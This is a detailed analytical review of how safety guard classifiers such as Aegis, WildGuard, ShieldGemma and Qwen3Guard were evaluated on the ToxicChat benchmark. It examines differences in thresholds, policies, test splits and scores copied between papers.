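Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA extended Llama Guard in *AEGIS*. They also took prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but generated the replies with the language model Mistral and had twelve annotators label the dialogues under the team's own policy. That policy includes profanity, harassment and threats, which Llama Guard's policy lacks. The annotators labelled each dialogue as a whole rather than labelling prompts and replies separately, which differs slightly from ToxicChat, where the label applies only to the prompt.

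The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. They could label unclear cases "Needs Caution", which makes up about 13% of the annotations. NVIDIA trained two versions of the guard, Aegis Defensive with "Needs Caution" counted as unsafe and Aegis Permissive with it counted as safe.

Both versions are Llama Guard with low-rank adapters (LoRA), trained on 11,000 of the annotated samples. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

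$$W' = W + BA$$

Here B has only r columns and A only r rows, and NVIDIA set r to 16. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, whereas the two narrow matrices together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. NVIDIA therefore adjusted Llama Guard without retraining all its weights, and users of Aegis must first obtain access to Meta's original model, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The researchers also trained a defensive version of NeMo 43B, NVIDIA's much larger general-purpose language model. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a successor to Aegis that uses Llama 3.1 8B instead of Llama Guard.

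| Model | Policy in the prompt | ToxicChat AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 | F1 on NVIDIA's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | – | 0.532 (copied) | – | 0.24 |
| OpenAI endpoint | – | 0.588 (copied) | – | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard, retested | Llama Guard's default | 0.664 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Aegis Defensive | NVIDIA's, with definitions | 0.699 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Aegis Permissive | NVIDIA's, with definitions | 0.703 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
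| NeMo 43B, before training | NVIDIA's, category names only | – | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| NeMo 43B Defensive | NVIDIA's, category names only | – | 0.66 | 0.89 |

Ghosh and colleagues copied the two APIs' ToxicChat scores from Meta's paper and tested the APIs only on NVIDIA's data. The gap of 0.115 between Aegis Permissive and OpenAI's endpoint may therefore reflect differences between the two laboratories' procedures as well as between the two classifiers. Ghosh and colleagues ran both Aegis and Llama Guard on ToxicChat, so only the gap between those two comes from the same tester.

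Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training, because the Aegis versions also used NVIDIA's longer policy, while the original Llama Guard used its six default categories. Part of the gain could come from adding profanity and harassment to the prompt. The paper includes no test of the original Llama Guard with NVIDIA's policy, which would have separated the two effects. The comparison between the two NeMo models is cleaner because both had the same policy in the prompt. Training raised their F1 from 0.47 to 0.66, but NeMo 43B, unlike Llama Guard, had no earlier training as a guard, so it had more to learn.

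On ToxicChat, Permissive's F1 is four points higher than Defensive's, but their AUPRCs differ by only 0.004. The two versions rank the prompts about equally well, and Defensive flags more of them. Flagging more lowers F1 on ToxicChat, where 93% of the prompts are non-toxic, but raises it on NVIDIA's own test set, where at least 53% of the examples are unsafe. Defensive leads there by nine points of F1 and the AUPRCs are identical at 0.941, so choosing between the versions is mostly a matter of choosing a threshold.

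### Why Llama Guard scored higher in later tests

Ghosh and colleagues noted that their ToxicChat score for Llama Guard was slightly better than Meta's, but did not explain why. Other teams then got even higher scores, including those reported in *HarmAug* (2024), a paper on training small guard models to imitate large ones.

| ToxicChat AUPRC | Llama Guard | OpenAI endpoint | Llama Guard's lead |
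|---|---|---|---|
| Inan and colleagues | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.038 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 0.664 | copied | – |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.701 | 0.631 | 0.070 |
| *R²-Guard* | 0.698 | 0.617 | 0.081 |
| *HarmAug* | 0.700 | 0.621 | 0.080 |

Outside testers found that Llama Guard's lead over OpenAI's endpoint was about twice what Meta had reported, even though OpenAI had updated the endpoint in the meantime. This comparison gives no sign that Meta exaggerated the lead, which is the usual suspicion when developers test their own models.

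The choice of test prompts can't explain the rise. Hu and colleagues used the full test half, including the prompts that Perspective had labelled, and extra non-toxic prompts can lower an AUPRC but not raise it. If Meta used only the human-labelled part, its test was easier and should have given the higher score.

The most obvious possible cause is the policy. Meta used a description adapted to ToxicChat, whereas Ghosh and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and *R²-Guard* all kept Llama Guard's default instructions. A brief definition of toxicity may have been vaguer than the six categories it replaced. Meta had also trained Llama Guard to ignore harms missing from its policy, so it may have let through requests for weapons or drugs that ToxicChat's annotators considered toxic.

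On other datasets, however, adapting the prompt improved Llama Guard's results. On OpenAI's moderation test set, Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.837 with the default policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with a few examples added. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports the same pattern for Llama Guard 3, whose F1 on that set rose from 0.66 to 0.68 and then 0.70. In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024), the first Llama Guard flagged 49 of 210 chatbot replies that Perspective had scored as extremely toxic, and 68 when its prompt included Perspective's definitions. ToxicChat would have to be an exception, perhaps because it has no list of categories to copy.

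Revised labels are another possibility. Meta published its results before the January 2024 release of ToxicChat. Hu and colleagues probably used that release, since their count of 362 toxic test prompts matches it. The original paper's percentages imply 366 toxic prompts and 86 jailbreaking ones in the test half, while Hu and colleagues counted 362 and 91. A net change of four toxic labels is far too small to raise the AUPRC by 0.075, but there could have been many more corrections that cancelled out in the count, and corrected labels would tend to help a good classifier. OpenAI's scores also rose after Meta's test, and a tester's choice of policy can't explain that rise because the endpoint doesn't accept one. This is only weak support for revised labels, since OpenAI's model changed too.

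Differences in the testers' code seem to matter less, at least on OpenAI's test set. Ghosh and colleagues got 0.845 there with the default policy and considered Meta's result reproduced. Meta's score with that policy was 0.837, a difference of 0.008 (the better-known 0.847 used OpenAI's categories). On ToxicChat the code may have had a larger effect. Llama Guard's F1 was 0.58 in both *AEGIS* and *HarmAug*, but its AUPRC was 0.664 in *AEGIS* and 0.700 in *HarmAug*. The two teams may have gotten nearly the same yes-or-no verdicts but calculated the underlying scores differently. Rounding could cause this, because if many probabilities round to exactly 1, the ranking among the most suspicious prompts is lost.

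Testers can also go wrong because ToxicChat includes Vicuna's replies. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* instructs users to leave out the chatbot's reply when they check a user's message, and a tester who left it in would not be measuring how well the classifier judges the user's message alone.

The published figures do not separate the effects of policy and labels. Meta released Llama Guard's weights, so anyone with both sets of labels could separate them by testing both policies on each set. Until someone does, about 0.70 is the best estimate of the first Llama Guard's score with its default policy, and Meta's 0.626 is a poor baseline for newer guards tested under other conditions.

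The uncertainty also affects Aegis, whose published score of 0.703 is no better than what three other teams measured for Llama Guard, the model it was meant to improve. Still, Aegis seems to be the better guard on ToxicChat, whether because of its training or its longer policy. *HarmAug* tested both models under one procedure and found 0.746 for Aegis and 0.700 for Llama Guard. That gain of 0.045 is slightly larger than the one NVIDIA reported.

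## Developers' tests of their own models: WildGuard and ShieldGemma

In June 2024 the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released WildGuard and reported an F1 of 70.8% on ToxicChat. Google followed in July with ShieldGemma, whose three sizes scored between 69.4% and 72.9%. Google listed all these scores in one column, although they were calculated differently. ShieldGemma's are optimal F1 scores, taken at whichever threshold worked best on the test data, while WildGuard's is based on the labels the model outputs in ordinary use. These results are therefore fairly good evidence that ShieldGemma improved on the first Llama Guard, but very little evidence that it improved on WildGuard.

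### How WildGuard works

WildGuard takes a prompt and a chatbot's reply and predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. *WildGuard* gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. A correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a separate refusal label is needed to distinguish them. On ToxicChat, only the prediction about the prompt is scored, and the reply field is left empty.

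The developers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, on 86,759 examples. The counts in the paper add up to this breakdown:

| Source of the training examples | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic jailbreak-style prompts, many with replies | 40,356 | 47% |
| Synthetic direct requests, many with replies | 31,523 | 36% |
| Prompts that annotators wrote for older safety datasets | 9,491 | 11% |
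| GPT-4 examples built around replies that are hard to classify | 3,501 | 4% |
| Real users' prompts to chatbots | 1,888 | 2% |

GPT-4 wrote the direct requests. Some are harmful and others only look harmful, such as a question about how to "fire away with questions in a debate". To make the jailbreaks, the developers collected tactics from real conversations and rewrote direct requests using two to seven tactics at a time. They rewrote harmless requests in the same way, which should keep the model from assuming that any elaborately framed request is harmful. GPT-4 also checked many of the labels. In an audit of 500 examples, its labels for prompt harm matched the human annotators' majority vote 92% of the time.

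The prompts from real users are the part of WildGuard's training data that most resembles ToxicChat. They make up only 2% of that data, but WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat fell to 60.5% when it was trained without them. OpenAI's moderation endpoint labeled 944 of these prompts harmful and 944 benign. The endpoint misses most of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, so some of the 944 prompts it labeled benign are probably harmful.

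WildGuard's input includes an instruction to judge whether the request is harmful, but no policy defining "harmful". The definition comes entirely from the training data, so a user who wants a different one has to retrain the model. That data covers 13 kinds of harm and goes well beyond offensive language, including copyright violations, misinformation and the exposure of private information. WildGuard may therefore flag polite requests that ToxicChat's annotators labelled non-toxic.

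### WildGuard's lead on average and its place on ToxicChat

WildGuard's developers tested it and six alternatives on ToxicChat's 2,853 human-labelled test prompts, 362 of which are toxic. They also averaged each guard's F1 over ToxicChat and four other sets of prompts.

| Guard | F1 on ToxicChat (%) | Average F1 on five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis Permissive | 73.0 | 80.0 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 86.1 |
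| Aegis Defensive | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| Llama Guard | 61.6 | 74.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 | 77.0 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 25.4 | 41.8 |

WildGuard had the best average, but Aegis Permissive beat it on ToxicChat by 2.2 points. Nearly all of WildGuard's 6.1-point lead in the average comes from HarmBench, a set of 239 harmful requests on which WildGuard scored 98.9% and Aegis Permissive 70.5%. HarmBench and one other benchmark, SimpleSafetyTests, contain no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on both. On the three benchmarks that also contain harmless prompts, WildGuard averages 77.4% and Aegis Permissive 76.9%.

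The 2.2-point difference on ToxicChat is weak evidence too. With 362 toxic prompts, an F1 in the low seventies has a margin of error of plus or minus three to four points. Changing the base model also moves the score by more than 2.2 points. When the developers trained the same guard on six base models, its ToxicChat scores ranged from 70.8% with Mistral 7B, the version they released, to 73.8% with Llama 2 7B, which underlies both Llama Guard and Aegis. The Llama 2 version scored slightly higher than Aegis Permissive. A version of WildGuard trained only to classify prompts scored 73.0%. The developers evidently did not choose the released model for its ToxicChat score, which makes that score more credible than a developer's best result would be.

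WildGuard's developers tried several prompts with GPT-4 and kept the one that did best across their evaluations. Choosing the prompt on the test data gave GPT-4 some advantage. The prompt had GPT-4 judge whether "reasonable AI assistant policies" would allow an answer to the user's request, which is different from judging whether the request is toxic. WildGuard's 2.5-point lead over GPT-4 is too small to establish that it is the better classifier on ToxicChat, but the result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model anyone can download was competitive with a much larger commercial one by mid-2024.

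Models with similar F1 scores can also make quite different errors. *IntentionReasoner* (2025), which introduces a later guard model, reports error rates for the same models on ToxicChat. WildGuard missed 9.1% of the harmful prompts and flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones, while Aegis Permissive missed 33.1% and flagged 1.7%. Among 1,000 prompts, 70 of them harmful, WildGuard would catch about 64 harmful prompts and raise about 64 false alarms. Aegis Permissive would catch about 47 and raise about 16. Operators would prefer WildGuard if they worry more about missed attacks, and Aegis Permissive if they worry more about annoying ordinary users.

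### Why two teams scored Aegis differently

NVIDIA published lower ToxicChat scores for its own guards than the Allen Institute's researchers reported for the same guards two months later. One would expect the opposite if developers favored their own models and tested rivals carelessly. Both teams also tested the original Llama Guard and used OpenAI's moderation test set, so there are six scores to compare.

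| F1 (%) | ToxicChat, NVIDIA's test | ToxicChat, *WildGuard*'s test | OpenAI's set, NVIDIA's test | OpenAI's set, *WildGuard*'s test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 58 | 61.6 | 76 | 75.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | 64 | 70.0 | 68 | 67.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 68 | 73.0 | 77 | 74.7 |

The two papers differ in procedure, or at least in what they report. *WildGuard* reports testing on the human-labelled part of the test half, and its count of 362 toxic prompts matches the January 2024 labels. Ghosh and colleagues give the sizes of the other two test sets but not of ToxicChat, and they don't name the ToxicChat release. They used NVIDIA's own policy for Aegis and the default policy for Llama Guard. *WildGuard* does not specify which policy text the models received.

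The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA scored the models on more prompts, including those that Perspective API had labelled non-toxic. OpenAI's test set serves as a control because both teams used all 1,680 of its prompts. Their scores on it for Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive agree to within half a point, and a difference in policy or code would probably have shown up there too. Aegis Permissive is an exception, with NVIDIA's score 2.3 points higher. On ToxicChat, *WildGuard* reports higher scores than NVIDIA for all three models, as expected if its test left out a large block of prompts that could only produce false alarms.

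The sizes of the gaps also fit this explanation. Aegis Defensive, which flags more harmless prompts than the other two models, has a gap of 6.0 points. The gap is 5.0 points for Aegis Permissive and 3.6 for Llama Guard, which flags the fewest. A rough calculation using the miss rates from *IntentionReasoner* shows that about 85 extra false alarms would produce the gap for Aegis Defensive, 50 for Aegis Permissive and 35 for Llama Guard. The filtered part of the test half has about 2,230 prompts, so the false alarm rates would be 1.5% to 4%, which is plausible. The explanation is still an inference, since NVIDIA has not stated which prompts it used, and different labels could account for part of the gap.

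Comparing scores across the two papers can reverse a ranking. Aegis Permissive scores higher than WildGuard under the Allen Institute's procedure, but the 68% that NVIDIA reported for Aegis Permissive is lower than WildGuard's 70.8%.

### How ShieldGemma works

In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticised existing guards for coming in only one size and, in some cases, for giving only a yes-or-no answer. Google therefore fine-tuned its Gemma 2 language model in three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and designed the guard to return a probability for each kind of harm.

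ShieldGemma's policy has six harm types: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity and profanity. The input contains the user's prompt, the definition of one harm type and a question about whether the prompt violates it. The guard's answer begins with "Yes" or "No", and the score comes from the log-likelihoods of those two tokens:

$$p_h = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/T}+\alpha}{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/T}+e^{\ell_{\text{No}}/T}+2\alpha}$$

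The temperature T makes the scores more or less extreme, and α moves them towards one half. For the published tests, Google set T to 1 and α to 0, which reduces the formula to the one for Llama Guard, with "Yes" and "No" in place of "unsafe" and "safe".

Zeng and colleagues scored each ToxicChat prompt by asking ShieldGemma about each of six harm types separately and taking the highest score, as Meta had done with the APIs' categories. If each question wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, the combination would wrongly flag nearly 6%.

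Most of ShieldGemma's training data is synthetic. Google's Gemini model generated 100,000 prompts and prompt-reply pairs from lists of sensitive topics and typical uses of a chatbot, such as writing an email or a report. The developers added 20,000 variations meant to be harder or more diverse, and 14,000 examples from Anthropic's harmlessness data. An earlier Gemma model then scored all the examples, and the developers kept 15,000, mostly ones with scores close to 0.5, because a model learns least from examples it can already classify confidently. Three people labelled each example, and the developers used the majority label. They trained on 10,500 of the 15,000, about as many examples as Meta had used for Llama Guard.

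None of this data came from the public chatbots that supplied WildGuard's real-user prompts. The synthetic prompts also do not target two of the six harm types, violence and obscenity. Google's own test set of 4,500 examples contains just 40 labelled as obscene. Those 40 give little basis for judging ToxicChat, which is built on a definition of offensive language, so the benchmark is a fairly demanding test of how well ShieldGemma generalises.

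### Two kinds of F1 in one column

Google's table gives the following results for ToxicChat. The last column is not in the original.

| Model | F1 (%) | AUPRC | What the F1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 70.4 | 0.778 | optimal |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4 | 0.782 | optimal |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 72.9 | 0.811 | optimal |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | – | fixed verdicts |
| GPT-4 | 68.3 | – | fixed verdicts |
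| Llama Guard | 61.6 | 0.626 | fixed verdicts |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 | – | fixed verdicts |
| OpenAI endpoint | 25.4 | 0.588 | fixed verdicts |

The caption describes all the F1 scores as optimal. But according to the paper's description of the experiment, only models that return probabilities get an optimal F1, along with an AUPRC, and models that return only a binary result get an ordinary F1. The OpenAI endpoint and Llama Guard both return probabilities, so by that rule their scores should be optimal, but they are not.

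For the endpoint, this follows from the table alone. Suppose a classifier's optimal F1 is f. No threshold then gives it an F1 above f, so the formula for F1 limits its precision P at each recall R:

$$P \le \frac{fR}{2R-f} \quad\text{for}\quad R \ge \frac{f}{2-f}$$

At lower recall, precision can be as high as 1. The largest possible AUPRC is the area under this limit:

$$\text{AUPRC}_{\max} = \frac{f}{2-f} + \int_{f/(2-f)}^{1} \frac{fR}{2R-f}\,dR$$

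A classifier with an optimal F1 of 25.4% can have an AUPRC of at most about 0.32. The table gives the endpoint an AUPRC of 0.588, so 25.4% cannot be its optimal F1. LMSYS had measured an F1 of 61.4% for the endpoint by lowering its threshold to 0.02.

The caption also leaves out the main source of the baseline figures, citing only Ghosh and colleagues and Inan and colleagues. The two AUPRCs come from Inan and colleagues, but their paper has no F1 for ToxicChat. Ghosh and colleagues have one for Llama Guard, but it is 58%, and they did not test Llama Guard 2, WildGuard or GPT-4 on ToxicChat. Google almost certainly copied the baseline F1 scores from *WildGuard*, because all five match exactly, as do the five for OpenAI's test set in the next column.

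As a result, some rows combine results from largely unrelated tests. The Llama Guard row pairs the Allen Institute's F1 with Meta's AUPRC, although the two teams may have used different policies, prompts and labels. The GPT-4 row covers two models. Google ran the June 2023 version on its own test data, but the 68.3% on ToxicChat comes from WildGuard, which used the January 2024 version and a different prompt.

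Google also left Aegis out of its comparison, though it cites the Aegis paper. Aegis Permissive's 73.0% in the *WildGuard* table is the highest ToxicChat F1 in either comparison, 0.1 points above ShieldGemma 27B's optimal F1.

The mismatch also appears outside the paper. Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma prints the same table but labels every F1 score as optimal. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a moderation platform, lists 69.4% and 72.9% for the two larger ShieldGemma models as ordinary F1 scores, next to WildGuard's 70.8%.

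### How much of ShieldGemma's lead holds up

Zeng and colleagues write that all three ShieldGemma models outperform all the baselines. They report that the 9B model scores 10.8 points higher than Llama Guard in AUPRC and 4.3 points higher than WildGuard in F1, averaged over ToxicChat and OpenAI's test set. The comparison changes when the two benchmarks are considered separately.

| ShieldGemma 9B's lead, in points | ToxicChat | OpenAI's test set | Average |
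|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC, over Llama Guard | 15.6 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| F1, over WildGuard | −1.4 | 10.0 | 4.3 |

ShieldGemma does beat Llama Guard on AUPRC, though the table overstates the gain. The optimal F1 problem doesn't affect this comparison, but Google used Meta's low score of 0.626 for Llama Guard. Outside teams later measured about 0.70, which reduces ShieldGemma's lead on ToxicChat from 0.15–0.19 to 0.08–0.11, depending on its size. The lead could shrink a little more if Google used only the human-labelled prompts, on which a high AUPRC is easier to get. The paper describes ToxicChat as having 10,000 examples and does not name a split.

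The F1 lead over WildGuard comes entirely from OpenAI's test set. On ToxicChat, ShieldGemma's 2B and 9B models score below WildGuard even with the thresholds that maximise their F1. WildGuard's own optimal F1 is at least 70.8%, the score of its normal verdicts, and may be several points higher. If both teams used the same prompts, only the 27B model could be ahead, and its 2.1-point lead could disappear if WildGuard's threshold were also optimised. But if Google used the full test half or the whole dataset, the extra harmless prompts put ShieldGemma at a disadvantage, perhaps of several points. The published numbers are therefore not enough to determine which guard is better on ToxicChat.

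Google could have made a fairer comparison. It gave WildGuard no AUPRC because WildGuard returns a binary verdict, but the model's weights are public, so a tester can read the probability of that verdict, as with Llama Guard. *HoloAegis* (2026), a paper on a much smaller guard, took this approach with 1,500 ToxicChat prompts. It reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random toxic prompt scores higher than a random non-toxic one. WildGuard reached 0.963 and ShieldGemma 2B reached 0.862, with widely separated confidence intervals. This is the best direct evidence on how well the two models rank prompts, but ShieldGemma 2B is the smallest ShieldGemma model and has less than a third of WildGuard's parameters.

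Later tests also show how much ShieldGemma's scores depend on the choice of threshold. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the models on the same number of ToxicChat prompts as the WildGuard team. The 9B model scored 67.9%, 1.5 points below its optimal F1 in Google's table, but the 2B model scored 6.9%, compared with an optimal F1 of 70.4%.

A drop this large might suggest a mistake in the test. In the same study, the 2B model scored 5.8% on SimpleSafetyTests, meaning it flagged only 3 of 100 plainly harmful prompts. But *IntentionReasoner* reports similar results. There, the 2B model missed 89.5% of harmful ToxicChat prompts and flagged only 0.4% of harmless ones, while the 9B model missed 39.8% and flagged 1.5%. The 2B model ranks the prompts reasonably well, but its probabilities are probably far too low for a cut-off of 0.5. Both teams could also have got these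 results by making the same error in the input format.

Google's paper advises developers to adjust the thresholds for their own use, and recommends using the models only for their "Yes" and "No" scores. A developer with labelled examples of real traffic could use them to set a threshold and might get close to the optimal F1. Based on these two teams' results, using the 2B model with a threshold of 0.5 would let through about nine in ten toxic prompts.

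## Scores published since 2025 and where their comparison figures come from

Developers of guard models released since 2025 report F1 scores on ToxicChat of up to 84.5%. The highest scores belong to guards whose training data included the training half of ToxicChat. Among guards with no reported training on it, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard leads with 82.8%, but its score drops by about 13 points if the tester counts borderline prompts as unsafe. Older guards usually score much lower in these papers, but several of the papers did not retest them and instead reprinted an October 2025 column of scores, some of which date from 2024.

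That column comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) and includes two guards not yet mentioned, NemoGuard and PolyGuard. NemoGuard is the Qwen Team's short name for the NVIDIA guard described in *Aegis2.0*. PolyGuard extends WildGuard's training data to 17 languages, according to *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), a paper on small, fast guards. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

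Four other developers have published ToxicChat scores for their own guards, in *OpenGuardrails* (the same month), ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (December 2025), *YuFeng-XGuard* (January 2026) and *HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026).

| Model | Published | F1 (%) | Threshold rule | Policy | Run or copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Oct 2025, Qwen Team | 53.8 | written verdict | not stated | probably run |
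| Llama Guard 4 12B | Oct 2025, Qwen Team | 51.3 | written verdict | not stated | probably run |
| WildGuard 7B | Oct 2025, Qwen Team | 70.8 | written verdict | learned in training | probably copied from 2024 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, 27B | Oct 2025, Qwen Team | 69.4, 72.9 (optimal F1) | best on the test data | Google's six harm types | copied from 2024 |
| NemoGuard 8B | Oct 2025, Qwen Team | 75.6 | written verdict | not stated | unclear |
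| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | Oct 2025, Qwen Team | 71.5 | written verdict | not stated | unclear |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Oct 2025, Qwen Team | 65.1 strict, 77.7 loose | written label, two modes | own, nine categories | run |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Oct 2025, Qwen Team | 69.5 strict, 82.8 loose | written label, two modes | own, nine categories | run |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Oct 2025, Qwen Team | 68.9 strict, 82.8 loose | written label, two modes | own, nine categories | run |
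| OpenGuardrails 3.3B | Oct 2025 | 79.1 | probability threshold, value not given | adjustable, setting not given | run |
| AprielGuard 8B | Dec 2025 | 73 | written verdict | own, 16 categories | run |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B, 8B | Jan 2026 | 74.4, 71.1 | probability of 0.5 | own built-in categories | run |
| HaloGuard 1.0 0.8B, 4B | July 2026 | 83.5, 84.5 | one per label, set on held-out data | own, 2,416 harmful subcategories | run |

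### Where the repeated scores come from

The Qwen Team most likely copied WildGuard's 70.8% on ToxicChat from the scores WildGuard's developers published in 2024. The team writes that it generally followed WildGuard's test settings for English data, but its table does not mark which scores it measured and which it took from other papers. WildGuard's row contains eleven scores for harmful prompts and replies that the developers had also published, and all eleven match to the decimal. A careful rerun with the developers' own code could produce the same numbers, but a separate table on detecting refusals gives only WildGuard's F1 and leaves its precision and recall blank, although anyone who had run the test would have had all three. The team did run WildGuard elsewhere, for example on a Chinese translation of ToxicChat, where it scored 65.6%.

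ShieldGemma's ToxicChat scores in the Qwen table, 69.4% and 72.9%, are almost certainly copied from Google's paper, which reports the same figures as optimal F1, the F1 at the best possible threshold. The rest of ShieldGemma's row must use a fixed threshold. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts, so optimal F1 on them would be 100%, but the table lists 60.6% and 83.7% for the 9B model.

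Llama Guard 3 and 4 came out after the WildGuard paper, so their scores cannot come from it, and the Qwen Team probably measured them. NemoGuard's 75.6% and PolyGuard's 71.5% may have been copied from another paper or measured by the Qwen Team. Both figures are at least in the right range, since *YuFeng-XGuard* later tested the two guards and reported 73.0% and 68.8%.

The copying is easier to establish for the papers that followed. *OpenGuardrails* compares its guard with 13 rows of scores on six English prompt benchmarks, and all 78 numbers are identical to the Qwen Team's. The eight comparison rows in *HaloGuard 1.0* also match the Qwen Team's on all seven benchmarks, another 56 numbers. Both papers repeat what looks like a misprint in the Qwen report, a score of 85.6% for the 4B model's strict mode on WildGuard's own test set. The Qwen report gives that score in its main table but 88.4%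 in a later one, although the two tables agree on the model's 13 other scores.

Copying also introduced errors. In its multilingual results, *OpenGuardrails* lists the strict-mode scores of Qwen3Guard 8B, with one digit changed, as those of the 4B model. It also gives the 8B model's loose-mode score on a set of toxic English text as 91.6%, but the Qwen Team reported 74.8%.

The latest reprint is in *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026), which introduces a guard for chatbot replies and repeats its predecessor's prompt results. The 70.8% it lists for WildGuard is a measurement from June 2024 that has passed through at least two other papers. The figure has now appeared in half a dozen tables, but reprinting it does not confirm it any further.

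Comparing a copied score with a new one is also risky, because the two tests may have used different data under the same name. This seems to have happened with SafeRLHF, a benchmark of chatbot replies. On this benchmark, *OpenGuardrails* reports 95.4% for its own guard and a copied 70.5% for Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode. *YuFeng-XGuard* and *AprielGuard* ran the same Qwen model on their own versions of SafeRLHF and report scores of about 91%. Most of the 25-point lead in *OpenGuardrails* therefore probably comes from the choice of test data. *OpenGuardrails* does not specify which ToxicChat prompts it used either, so its 79.1% could be a few points too high or too low relative to the scores around it.

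### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard outputs the same labels in both modes, and the mode only determines how the tester counts them. The policy defines content as controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or might be judged differently across applications.

The Qwen Team used models rather than people to decide which training examples were controversial. It split its training data into two parts and trained two models on each, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. In each pair, one model tended to call borderline cases safe and the other unsafe. (The report is inconsistent about which was which, but the method works either way.) The models trained on one part then labelled the other part, and when they gave an example different labels, it was marked "controversial". The "controversial" label therefore marks prompts whose classification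 changes with the balance of the training data.

A simple rule determines whether counting these prompts as unsafe helps or hurts. Suppose a guard flags c more prompts and a share q of them is toxic. In terms of the numbers of flagged and toxic prompts, its F1 becomes:

$$F_1' = \frac{2\,(TP + qc)}{\text{flagged} + \text{toxic} + c}$$

Strict mode flags more prompts than loose mode, and this raises F1 only if the toxic share of the extra prompts is greater than half the loose-mode F1. Loose mode scores 82.8%, so more than 41.4% of the extra prompts would have to be toxic.

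The controversial prompts in ToxicChat fall far short of that. The Qwen Team gives no counts, but we can estimate them roughly if it used the human-labelled test prompts, as WildGuard's developers did. Of those prompts, 362 are toxic. If the 4B model also flags 362 prompts in loose mode, an F1 of 82.8% means that about 300 flags are correct and the model misses 62 toxic prompts. For the F1 to fall to 69.5% in strict mode, the model must have labelled about 140 prompts controversial if none of them are toxic, or about 320 if they include all 62 missed prompts. In either case, at least four in five controversial prompts have a non-toxic label.

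The Qwen Team attributes this to policy, because ToxicChat's annotators were more permissive than those of some other benchmarks. The order is reversed on the prompts from NVIDIA's first Aegis test set, where the 4B model scores 90.8% in strict mode and 76.3% in loose mode. Policy is probably not the only reason. About 65% of those Aegis prompts are harmful, compared with 13% of ToxicChat's human-labelled ones, so a borderline prompt is more likely to be harmful in Aegis even if both sets of annotators apply the same standard.

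The team also trained the 4B model without the third label, and it scored 71.1% on ToxicChat. With the label, it scored 66.2% in strict mode and 80.9% in loose mode. A final round of cleaning the training labels with a larger model raised these scores to 69.5% and 82.8%. Most of Qwen3Guard's advantage over a two-label guard thus comes from labeling borderline prompts separately and then treating them as safe.

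Operators get this advantage only if they know beforehand which mode suits their traffic. The Qwen team calculated the average scores in its report as if they did, using the better mode for each benchmark. For the 8B model on English prompts, this gives an average of 90.0%, compared with 86.2% using strict mode throughout and 86.3% using loose mode throughout. Choosing the mode after seeing the results is a mild form of optimal F1, with only two thresholds to choose from. For a chatbot whose traffic resembles ToxicChat, loose mode would be a reasonable choice in advance, and 82.8% is a fair estimate of its score.

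Two other teams tested the 8B model and got loose scores less than two points below the Qwen Team's and strict scores five to six points below, so the gap between the modes was larger. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports 81.3% in loose mode and 63.7% in strict mode, and *AprielGuard* reports 81% and 63%. *AprielGuard* used 4,975 prompts, nearly the whole test half, so its test included the prompts that Perspective had labelled, and strict mode raises more false alarms on those.

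Wang and Li, who developed OpenGuardrails, object that Qwen3Guard's two modes are too crude, since an operator must accept or reject all controversial content at once. Their guard, like Llama Guard, gives a probability of "unsafe", and the operator sets a threshold on it. They offer settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 but do not say which one produced the 79.1%. They also argue that nobody can set such a threshold for Qwen3Guard, because it answers in structured text that begins with "Safety:". This seems too strong, since a tester who runs the public model could read the probabilities at the point where it writes a label, as with WildGuard.

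### What the newest scores are evidence of

HaloGuard 1.0 has the highest scores in the table, and its developers put the 4B version 8.9 points above the strongest rival on ToxicChat, NemoGuard (75.6%). But they copied only the strict-mode scores for Qwen3Guard. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard scores 82.8%, which reduces HaloGuard's lead to 1.7 points, within the margin of error for 362 toxic prompts. The omission hardly affects HaloGuard's lead on the average of all seven benchmarks, because Qwen3Guard's averages in the two modes are close. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard for models that process images as well as text, also tested Qwen3Guard only in strict mode.

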